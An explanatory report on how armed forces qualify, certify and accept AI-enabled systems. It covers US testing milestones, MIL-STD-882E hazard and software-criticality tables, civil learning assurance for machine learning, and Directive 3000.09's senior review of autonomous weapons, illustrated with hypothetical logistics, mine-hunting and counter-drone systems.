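# How armed forces test, certify and accept AI-enabled systems in proportion to benefit and risk

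## What it means to qualify an AI-enabled military system

In defence procurement, qualification is the process of showing with objective evidence that a system's design meets its specified requirements. Armed forces have long required it for aircraft, ships, missiles and the software inside them. Two other steps go with it: certification, an authority's formal statement that a product meets the applicable rules, and acceptance, the customer's decision to take the product into service with any limits and remaining risk. The same steps now apply to systems that contain artificial intelligence. US defence officials counted 378 uses of AI across their department as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress.

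An AI-enabled system is any system, weapon or not, that uses AI for some or all of its functions. An autonomous system can choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a human directing each one. Many systems are both, but a program that forecasts demand for spare parts can use AI without controlling anything. The automatic guns that warships have carried for decades to defend against incoming missiles are autonomous, but they follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Most of the difficulty in testing comes from machine learning, in which developers fit a model to examples instead of writing its rules.

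Three hypothetical examples illustrate the range of AI-enabled military systems. A logistics planner forecasts what units will need and proposes loads and routes, which a staff officer approves. A mine-hunting underwater vehicle searches the seabed for hours out of contact with its ship and labels each sonar echo as a mine or a harmless object. A counter-drone gun finds and tracks small aircraft with radar and cameras, and in one mode it selects targets and fires without human approval.

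### Three decisions and who makes them

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which established the European Defence Fund, defines qualification and certification. Qualification is "the entire process of demonstrating that the design" of a defence product, component or technology meets its specified requirements, with objective evidence that particular requirements have been met. Certification is the process by which a national authority confirms that the product complies with the applicable regulations. The article on definitions does not include acceptance, presumably because the fund pays for research and development and leaves states to decide what enters service.

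A system can be qualified and certified without being accepted. Suppose a navy specifies that a mine-hunting vehicle must find nine out of ten practice mines on a sandy bottom. The maker qualifies the design by running it over practice mines and recording how many it finds. An authority certifies that the battery is safe to carry aboard a ship. The navy may still reject the vehicle because its harbours are muddy, or accept it only for use on sand.

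The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out the division of labour in detail. The developer, usually a contractor, builds the system and runs the first tests. A programme manager, the official accountable for cost, schedule and performance, budgets for testing and works out which certifications the system needs. Each certifying authority is responsible for one subject, such as airworthiness, safety or data exchange with other systems. Each military department also has an operational test agency that reports to the head of its service, so the evaluators do not work for the people responsible for delivering the system.

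The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent authority on operational testing, sits above these agencies. For programmes on an oversight list, about 270 in 2023, DOT&E must approve the plan before any operational test begins, and it sends its own report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. A senior official called the milestone decision authority then decides whether the programme goes forward. A risk owner signs for the residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place and working.

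Typical users, such as soldiers, sailors or pilots, operate the system during operational tests and afterwards have to work within its limits. The Department of Defense lets the contractor's employees take part in those tests only to the extent that they would support the system in real missions. Otherwise the results would partly reflect the skill of the contractor's engineers.

### The ordinary route into service

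Verification checks whether the builders met the specification, and validation checks whether the system does what its users need. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, matches these checks to two stages of testing in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). Developmental testing shows whether the design meets its technical requirements. Operational testing shows whether the system works for its mission when typical users operate it in realistic conditions.

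A major American programme, one that needs more than $525 million for development or $3.065 billion for procurement in 2020 dollars, passes three milestones. Milestone A follows a study of the kinds of equipment that could meet the need, and opens a phase of building prototypes and maturing technology. From then on, the programme manager works from a master plan. The Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)* describes this plan as the main tool for managing tests, which sets out the objectives, the measures, the resources and the decisions that each result will inform. Milestone B commits the department to full engineering development, where much of the developmental testing takes place. Milestone C opens limited production, and the test agency uses units from that line, or close equivalents, in initial operational testing. Federal law requires this test before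 a major programme can move to full-rate production.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the Air Force has traditionally tested systems (DAF is the Department of the Air Force). A system that fails developmental testing returns to its designers, and one that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. A system that passes both goes to an ordinary unit. The service declares initial operational capability when that unit can use the system effectively. Testing ends when the service declares full capability, sometimes years later, once the system can perform all its missions.

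Faster routes exist for urgent needs, prototypes and software. On these routes, early fielding in one theatre and for one tailored use may be supported by an operational assessment, which is a smaller test that can use pre-production equipment. The rules also change. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a new process for setting military requirements in January 2026 and an amended acquisition instruction in April 2026.

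The qualification route had a weakness even before AI. Officials write requirements early, and the final operational tests may come years later. Opponents change their equipment and tactics in the meantime, so a system can pass verification against the old requirements but fail validation against current conditions. The Defense Science Board found that this gap can seriously affect cost and schedule.

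### Where machine learning strains it

Reviewers of conventional software can read its design as well as test it. In gun-control software, for example, they can find the line that forbids firing into a certain arc, trace it to a requirement and check it. A neural network has no such line for telling a drone from a gull. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, identifies this as the difference from conventional systems, whose decision logic people code by hand.

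Training a model again on the same data may produce a different model, and the Department of Defense tells its testers to expect this. Training usually involves chance, for instance in the starting values and the order of the examples. Evidence about one trained version therefore does not automatically apply to the next. Some models also give different answers to the same input, so a single passed trial is weaker evidence than it would be for a machine that always responds the same way.

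An AI-enabled system's performance also depends on its training data. If the mine-hunting vehicle learned from sonar images of sand, a high score on more images of sand is little evidence that it will work over kelp or mud. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in training or testing and the data encountered in use. The National Academies treat it as certain that fielded models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Even a new sensor can cause a shift when the sea itself has not changed. Developers and testers therefore need to state an operating domain, meaning the places, weather, targets, opponents and tasks the system is designed for, and check how well the test data cover it.

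Testing cannot cover every combination of conditions. For the counter-drone gun, ten conditions, such as light, rain, range and type of drone, with five settings each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one trial a minute, day and night, testing them all would take more than eighteen years. Testers of ordinary software have the same problem. They choose trials so that every pair or triple of settings occurs at least once, which takes dozens or hundreds of trials, and use physics or readable code to infer how the system will behave in the combinations they haven't tested. That inference is much less secure for a learned model, because it may give different labels to two scenes that look alike to a person, and an opponent has good reason to look for such cases. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled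 Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components, and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

Autonomy removes another safeguard, the human operator. In a crewed system, testers can count on a trained operator to notice when something looks wrong and compensate. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) cites the removal of human operators as a reason to evaluate autonomous systems repeatedly as their capabilities grow.

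The last difficulty is that systems change after delivery, and it grows with the speed of change. The Defense Science Board gives three examples. A program that recognises major combat vehicles needs few updates because the vehicles and sensors change slowly. Independent testers can check each version, and the board considers present methods generally adequate. A jammer against roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours, so testing must be automated, with a human tester reviewing the results. An electronic-warfare system that adapts to enemy signals during an engagement leaves no time for human review. For that case, the board proposes guardrails on inputs and outputs, tested before deployment, and an alarm that alerts operators when the system meets data unlike its training data.

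The National Academies are more critical and conclude that the old process, which sharply separates developmental from operational testing, fails when applied to AI. The board's graded view seems more accurate for updates, since a model that rarely changes can go through the old process. But updating a model less often doesn't solve the other problems. For example, a tank crew can weld a cage over the turret in an afternoon, which can change the outline that a recognition model learned to identify.

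For systems that do change, testing can no longer end at the last gate. The Department of Defense now wants programme managers to set triggers for fresh evaluation after fielding, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. Its AI manual also calls for a monitoring plan, timely detection of data drift and the means to return to an earlier version. Aircraft and vehicles also need equipment to record sensor data and send it home for retraining, but the National Academies point out that forward units in a war often lack the bandwidth to send it.

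Official methods also lag behind the technology in use. The Department of Defense built its December 2024 manual around supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. In 2025 the department added two guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) from its developmental testers and another for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command has already used Anthropic's generative model Claude, through the Maven targeting software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign against Iran. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of leading commercial models within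 30 days of their release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute.

### How much evidence is enough

No amount of testing can prove a system fit for use, so someone has to decide how much to require. Proportionate qualification means that the amount of evidence, the independence of those who gather it and the rank of the person who signs all rise with the harm the system could do and how much the user relies on it. Expected benefit counts in favour of requiring less. The three invented systems differ on each of these points.

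| System | A serious error | What could catch it | Cost of going without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics planner | Fuel or ammunition goes to the wrong unit | A staff officer who checks the plan | Slower planning and larger stockpiles |
| Mine-hunting vehicle | It misses a mine in a lane that ships then use | A second search with another sensor | Divers and crewed ships enter the minefield |
| Counter-drone gun | It fires on a friendly aircraft | In automatic mode, only limits built in beforehand | Drones reach the people it would have protected |

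For the planner, it might be enough to compare its plans with past ones, try it with a working staff, and have someone fairly junior approve it. The gun in automatic mode needs independent live trials, analysis of what happens when parts fail, and a decision by someone very senior. Safety standards turn these intuitions into grades, often with a matrix of severity against likelihood, and policies on autonomous weapons specify which officials must approve such weapons.

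A system can move up the scale with no change to its software if people come to rely on it more. If the staff officer stops reading the planner's proposals because they have been right for months, the check listed in the table no longer happens. Kane and Chaudhry see the same danger in generative models, whose fluent recommendations, complete with coordinates and priorities, can lead people to defer to them.

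Benefit is harder to account for. A base that loses people to drones every week has good reason to accept an anti-drone gun with less test evidence than it would require in peacetime, perhaps only for firing out to sea and with a human approving each shot. The urgency changes which risks are worth taking, but it does not make the gun safer. The benefit also depends on how well the gun performs. If nobody has shown that it hits drones, the lives it would save are as uncertain as the accidents it might cause, so urgency cannot replace testing altogether.

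American rules come close to this idea but do not state it outright. The Department of Defense requires a "risk-based level of testing", an assessment of how much independent testing a programme needs given the decision at hand and the data already available. It also requires a separate study of risks to the mission. DOT&E oversees programmes that are expensive, that attract strong interest from Congress or the department, or that provide a critical fighting capability. Price is a poor guide to harm when a cheap software update can change what a gun shoots at, so oversight of risky systems depends heavily on the last criterion and on the judgement of whoever applies it.

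The evidence comes in several kinds. Statistical theory gives the number of trials without failure that would support a claim about rare accidents. Tests on data withheld from the developer measure how well a model handles examples it has not seen. Simulation covers situations too dangerous or too numerous to stage, and live trials on a range test the whole system, including the people involved. Records from systems in service show how they performed in conditions testers did not choose. Audits and surveys show whether organisations did the testing their rules require. An assurance case, a structured argument that a system is good enough for a stated use in stated conditions, can bring this evidence together for the person who must sign off on the system.

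## How safety standards grade hazards and set the effort required

The US Department of Defense grades hazards with MIL-STD-882E, its standard practice for system safety. The full text dates from 2012, and the latest edition listed in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is an amended one from September 2023 called Change 1. Change 1 carried out part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that industrial standards lack the distinction between harm to civilians and harm to combatants.

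The method starts from hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012) defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. Because the harm must be unintentional, the definition excludes what a weapon does to its proper target. A counter-drone gun causes a mishap if it hits a friendly helicopter, but not if it destroys an enemy drone.

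### From hazard to signature

Engineers first give each hazard a severity category. Catastrophic covers death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal covers an injury that causes at least one lost working day, or a loss of at least $100,000, and Negligible covers anything less. Environmental damage has its own scale. Any number of deaths counts as Catastrophic, so the categories do not distinguish a gun that might kill one soldier from one that might bring down a full transport aircraft.

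Next comes probability. The mandatory part of the standard describes the levels in words, and an appendix offers example numbers. Severity and probability together give the level of risk:

| Probability (example values) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
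| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that a design change has removed completely. No amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move a hazard to this level, and a Catastrophic hazard that still exists is therefore never rated a Low risk.

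The probabilities need a unit of exposure, which the appendix allows to be a firing, a flight hour or the life of one item. The choice can change the risk level assigned to the same gun. Suppose the gun wrongly fires on a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 engagements. Per engagement, the probability is Remote and the risk is Serious. If each gun fights 1,000 engagements in its life, the chance of at least one such mishap per gun is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which is Probable and makes the risk High. Programmes have to record which numerical definitions they used, and a reader of a risk assessment should look for them first.

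Who may accept a risk depends on its level. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks. Serious risks must be accepted at the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top procurement official of a military department, or to the Pentagon-wide equivalent. For Serious and High risks, a user representative of the same rank as the person accepting the risk must also formally agree. These steps must be completed before anyone is exposed to the hazard, so a live trial may need its own sign-off.

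Engineers are expected to reduce the risk before asking for a signature, and the standard ranks the ways to do this by effectiveness. The most effective is to eliminate the hazard through design. Design changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe come next, followed by engineered devices such as interlocks, and then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone when the hazard is Catastrophic or Critical.

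### How software gets its grade

The probability column is hard to fill in for software. Engineers can estimate how quickly a pump will wear out from records of similar pumps. A software fault, however, is a design mistake that is present in every copy and has no effect until a particular input triggers it. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Its engineers therefore grade software by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has over the hazard.

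They begin by listing the functions that could contribute to a mishap. They assign each function one of five control categories, from autonomous to no safety impact, and look up the category against severity. The result is a software criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
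| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information that calls for an immediate set response from the operator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another party must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
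| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then fixes the "level of rigour", the minimum analysis and testing that the software must go through:

| Index | Minimum work | Risk level if the work is missing |
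|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the grade | Not a safety matter |

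The last column means a programme may skip the work if someone accepts the resulting risk. The programme manager must either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment at the level shown. Together with the acceptance rules, this means a programme manager can accept the risk from missing work at index 3 or 4 without higher approval, but only the top procurement official can accept it at index 1.

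The index measures the effort required, not the risk, so an index of 1 doesn't make a design unacceptable. When the work is complete, engineers use the results to judge how much the software adds to the risk of each mishap, and that judgement goes into the ordinary acceptance process.

### Grading the three systems

The logistics planner from the opening examples proposes loads that a staff officer approves. Suppose its worst credible mishap is an overloaded pallet that injures a handler, who misses a week of work. The severity is Marginal and the software is Influential, so the index is 4 and safety testing is enough. If the planner also worked out how to balance cargo in an aircraft, a mistake could kill the crew. The severity would become Catastrophic, the control category would rise to at least 3, and the index would be 2.

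For the mine-hunting vehicle, the dangerous error is a missed mine in a lane that ships then use, which is Catastrophic. The vehicle only supplies information, but ships depend on that information for their safety. With several independent safeguards, such as a second search with a different sensor and a lead ship built to survive a blast, the vehicle fits category 3 and gets an index of 2. If the navy relies on the vehicle alone, category 2 seems the better fit, because a missed mine would then allow the mishap to happen. The index becomes 1, so the navy's choice of tactics changes the amount of software analysis required.

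In automatic mode, the counter-drone gun is category 1 with an index of 1, because it could kill people on a friendly aircraft and nobody can step in. Giving an operator a stop button and enough time to use it moves the gun to category 2, but the index for a Catastrophic hazard is still 1. Requiring the operator to confirm every shot can move it to category 3 and an index of 2.

The confirmation step removes one task, code analysis. It also lowers the risk level of unfinished work from High to Serious, so a less senior official can accept it. Engineers have to assess hazards across all of a system's modes, so a gun that normally requires confirmation but has an automatic setting for mass attacks must be graded on its automatic setting.

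### When the human check is nominal

A confirmation step can lower the grade without lowering the risk. If an operator has two seconds, sees only the red symbol that the software has drawn, and presses "confirm" almost every time, the software in effect still chooses the targets. But the programme can cite the confirmation step to request category 3, and it has a reason to do so because the lower index means less work and easier sign-off.

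Category 3 of the standard calls for redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, redundant sources of safety information, and protection that responds in the time available. An operator who sees only the software's own symbol is not a second source of information. On a strict reading, this gun therefore belongs in category 2 at best, where its index is 1. The ranking of safeguards also supports this classification, because an operator's procedure is among the weakest kinds.

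The defence is weaker when engineers rate the remaining risk. An optional appendix to the standard offers criteria for rating software defects that could lead to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap by how many barriers remain. One remaining "independent functioning interlock or human action" makes the risk Serious, two make it Medium and three make it Low. A mechanical stop that keeps the barrel away from a runway therefore counts the same as an officer pressing a button. Three officers looking at the same faulty display could be counted as three barriers unless the analyst insists that they are not independent.

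System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a different kind of hazard analysis that deals with the operator more directly. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how a US Army aviation safety office uses it. Analysts diagram the people and machines that control a process and the commands and feedback that pass between them. For every command, they ask whether harm could follow from not giving it, giving it, giving it too early, too late or out of order, stopping it too soon, or letting it run too long. They then look for possible causes, including training, doctrine and missing feedback.

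For the gun, the method treats the operator's "confirm" as a command that can itself be unsafe. The analyst has to ask why someone would confirm a shot at a friendly helicopter, and one obvious reason is a display that shows only the software's assessment. The method also covers accidents in which no part has failed, and on a future helicopter programme it exposed missing interfaces and produced new test cases. It doesn't measure how often operators catch errors, which takes trials with real crews. Mutuel calls it an avenue, "not a complete solution".

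The table is still usable despite the objection, but its result depends heavily on the person who fills it in. Before giving credit for the operator's check, someone has to verify what the operator can see and how much time the operator has.

### British and civil aviation standards

The United Kingdom leaves more of the method to the contractor. Defence Standard 00-056 sets requirements for managing safety, and Defence Standard 00-055 covers software and other programmable parts. The contractor writes a safety case, an assurance case about safety, and must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, which British safety law also uses, a further precaution is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In the early 1990s, 00-055 required mathematical proof for the most critical software, but contractors can now propose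 a recognised civil standard and justify the choice. This is more flexible for a new technology than the American table, but it leaves more work for the assessor, who must decide whether the argument holds.

Contractors often choose DO-178C, the main civil standard for airborne software. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft system sets the level, which determines the objectives the developer must meet and how independent the checkers must be. Like the American military method, DO-178C specifies a required amount of work instead of a failure probability for the software. It has no separate scale for autonomy, so a designer has to address the human's role during the system assessment.

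### Why reviewing the code says little about a trained network

At level A of DO-178C, testers must show that every condition in every decision in the code can by itself change that decision's outcome. This is a demanding check on hand-written logic, where the designer wrote each branch for a purpose. But a neural network's behaviour comes from its trained numbers. The code that runs it mostly repeats multiplication and addition, so a few images can exercise nearly all of it without showing how the network will label the next image.

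The gap matters for the gun because removing the operator's confirmation changes the index from 2 to 1, and the American table then adds code analysis, which is probably the least informative task for a learned model. Code analysis is still worthwhile for the ordinary software around the network, such as the part that passes a firing command to the motors.

Low-risk uses are easier to fit into the existing rules. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviews the DO-178C objectives for a machine-learning workflow and concludes that a developer can satisfy the level D objectives, despite major incompatibilities between machine-learning and conventional software development. Level D has a limited set of objectives that does not include code coverage, so the result is little evidence that machine-learning software could meet levels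 A to C. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that machine-learning software should not count as "classical" software, and points out that machine learning and safety analysis both already rely on statistics.

The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns aircraft programmes that neural networks and similar designs typically fail to meet some of the verification expectations in its airworthiness handbook. It says programmes may need special architectures and a tailored set of criteria, and should consult airworthiness specialists early. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026) reports that a new edition of the handbook, dated May 2026, separates the checks due before flight testing from those due before operations.

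Revision of MIL-STD-882E has been slower. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the cover letter of a draft successor from January 2021, which called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft was to include a separate criticality index for AI, which was unfinished. A joint working group took over later that year. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that the group's technical team had listed 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The group had not yet decided whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. Rather than wait, the Army office that Mutuel describes began rewriting its own software safety regulation, including the criteria for control authority and for the level of rigour.

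### What civil guidance on machine learning adds

Civil aviation has done more to work out what should replace analysis of the code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean introduced the idea of "learning assurance" in 2020, and a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, has turned it into a draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, 2025) applies a 2024 draft to two hypothetical military systems.

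Engineers usually draw software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code, then up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds another V in front, making a W. In the added V, developers define the operating domain, write requirements for the data, train the model, and check both data and model against the requirements. In the second V, they build the trained model into the aircraft's software and hardware and test it there.

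In the refuelling example, a tanker's cameras film an approaching aircraft, and a network marks its position in the picture. One requirement is that the network must work under clear and cloudy skies. The engineers refine this into four lighting conditions: sunny mornings, cloudy mornings, sunny afternoons and cloudy afternoons. They require each condition to make up a quarter of the images in the training set and the main test sets, and define how to measure brightness so that someone can check. A reviewer can then trace the requirement to the contents of a dataset, rather than to lines of code as in ordinary software.

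Further requirements keep each image in only one dataset, so that the model is never tested on images used in training. Others call for separate tests of how the model handles unfamiliar examples and disturbances, such as the refuelling boom blocking the view, and of how well it estimates its own uncertainty. These requirements address what could go wrong with a network much more directly than a review of its code would. But the draft covers only supervised learning that ends before delivery, and the choice of four lighting conditions is still a human judgement about what matters, so a network could meet every requirement and still fail at dusk. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that EASA and its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration, are still developing their guidance.

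### What military aviation may need to do differently

EASA's rules exclude military aircraft, which each European state certifies for itself. In a 2023 master's thesis in Munich, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart finds that military work on certifying AI has fallen behind civil work. Capdevila Llompart argues that military aviation is especially difficult because of its missions, threats and certification frameworks, and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement to fill the gap.

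In their 2025 paper, De Cacqueray and two colleagues at Airbus Defence and Space find the civil process usable but harder to apply under some military conditions. One such condition is secrecy, which may prevent a customer from telling the developer where and how a system will operate. The operating domain is then incomplete or wrong, and the error carries over into every data requirement. Secrecy also keeps real images scarce. They suggest involving the customer in training the model and filling gaps with synthetic data. The customer's involvement looks more important, because synthetic images cannot make up for a poorly described domain.

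Opponents who adapt are another difficulty. The paper's other example is a drone that recognises vehicles, bases and weapons in infrared images and reports them to a human operator. Decoys must appear in 10% of the images in most of its datasets and in 40% of those in the robustness test. That is a sensible start, but an enemy who learns which decoys fail will build different ones. The model will then need frequent updates, and each may require a new round of certification or qualification. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect updates to come faster than in civil aviation and think the draft standard may need to change to allow for this. The draft does not cover learning during operations, which they raise as a possibility.

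The target recogniser also shows a problem with the civil scale. Its safety assessment puts it at level E, no effect on safety, presumably because a wrong label does not endanger the drone's flight and a human makes the decisions. Yet a wrong label could lead that human to attack a bus. Under the American military table, the recogniser's index would probably be 2 because it informs a decision with Catastrophic consequences, or 1 if the operator has no other source of information. The paper recommends learning assurance for the recogniser despite the level E grade, because the mission depends on it. An armed force that borrows the civil levels has to add harm on the ground to them, or its target recognition software can be graded as having no effect on safety.

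## What military AI policies require before approval

Safety standards determine how much analysis a hazard needs and who may accept the remaining risk. Policies on military AI add requirements, such as extra tests for software that learns and approval by senior officials for weapons that choose their own targets. The United States has published the most detailed rules, and since January 2026 its government has been trying to speed up the process.

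### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, although its software may find them, rank them and choose when to fire. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but a missile sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous because naming a model does not count as selecting a target. The definition covers weapons with or without AI, including both an old ship-defence gun with hand-written rules and a drone guided by a neural network.

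The testing requirements apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of its procurement route or whether DOT&E oversees it. The service that owns the weapon must verify and validate its hardware and software and run realistic developmental and operational tests. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an adaptive enemy, that failures are unlikely and limited in effect, and that each engagement stays within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

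The directive does not quantify sufficient confidence, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Quick reprogramming helps against an enemy who changes tactics, but it also produces frequent new versions. After initial operational testing, testers must check that further changes have not degraded critical safety features. They also look for new operating states, such as a mode in which a gun tracks several aircraft at once, and tailor extra tests to each at DOT&E's direction. If an update changes how the weapon can move from one state to another, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

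These triggers suit conventional software better than learned models. Retraining can change which aircraft a gun labels as hostile without adding or reordering states. Testers would have to catch that change under the directive's vaguer heading, "other relevant changes".

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials at each of two stages, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-highest military officer) take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Fielding means any operational use, even of prototypes, so a weapon bought through a fast procurement route still needs the second approval.

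Before development, the three officials must confirm that the weapon's design will let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They must also confirm that the planned tests meet a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Before fielding, they must confirm that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough. Trained operators, a completed legal review and a scheme for monitoring changes in data, environment and use must also be in place.

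### Which weapons skip the senior review

The directive includes a flow chart that officials use to decide which weapons are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Autonomous weapons that fire at equipment, not people, under an operator's supervision are also exempt if they are used to defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, or to defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks. The directive does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system.

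The rules sort versions of the three hypothetical systems like this:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics planner | No | It is not a weapon |
| Mine-hunting vehicle | No | It is unarmed |
| The same vehicle, carrying charges to destroy the mines it finds while out of contact | Yes | It selects and attacks targets with no operator supervising |
| Counter-drone gun that always needs an operator to select the target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
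| Counter-drone gun with an automatic mode, defending a base, with an operator who can stop it | No | It falls under the exemption for supervised defence |
| The same gun with nobody supervising | Yes | The exemption requires an operator able to intervene |

Under the safety standard, the automatic mode of the gun in the fifth row has a software criticality index of 1, the most demanding grade, even when an operator has a stop button. But the directive exempts the same gun from its most senior review. The reason is that a base under mass attack has little time for human decisions, and navies have long experience with automatic guns. However, experience with hand-written rules is little help in predicting how a learned model will separate a drone from a friendly helicopter.

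The exemption also depends on the operator having a real chance to intervene, because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

An exempt weapon must still go through testing and legal review. Pentagon guidance is supposed to make programmes record why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials can advise the armed services on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks. Approved weapons need a new review if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially enough to fall outside the original approval. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear when a model that engineers retrain every month would need a new review.

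The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The service must still test the weapon, because the waiver does not cover the separate section on testing duties. However, the three officials need not check the results.

According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, partly by adding the flow chart and working group, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. It also criticised the directive for not covering the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

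The Pentagon keeps its reviews largely secret. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it still shared little information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons officials have reviewed, how many they have turned down, or how much test evidence satisfied them.

### The manual for testing AI

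Directive 3000.09 leaves testing methods to other documents. In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems whether or not they are weapons, including the logistics planner and the mine-hunting vehicle. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Systems that use either one still need operational testing under the department's general instruction, and weapons that contain either are still subject to the directive, but testers have no procedures designed for them.

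The manual ties the amount of operational testing to the risk-based assessment that the general instruction already requires, but it does not set out any levels. It has no table like the one in the safety standard, which assigns a list of tasks to each grade of software, so two test agencies could plan very different trials for the same gun and both comply.

The manual requires a programme's master plan to include a "model card" for each model, a short document on its capabilities, limits and measured performance. Test plans must state how often developers train the models and which data are real and which synthetic. Testers also reserve some data that developers never see. They work with the programme manager on contracts that give testers access to training data, trained models and training methods. These terms have to be agreed early, because a commercial supplier may have little reason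 to hand over this material once it has been paid.

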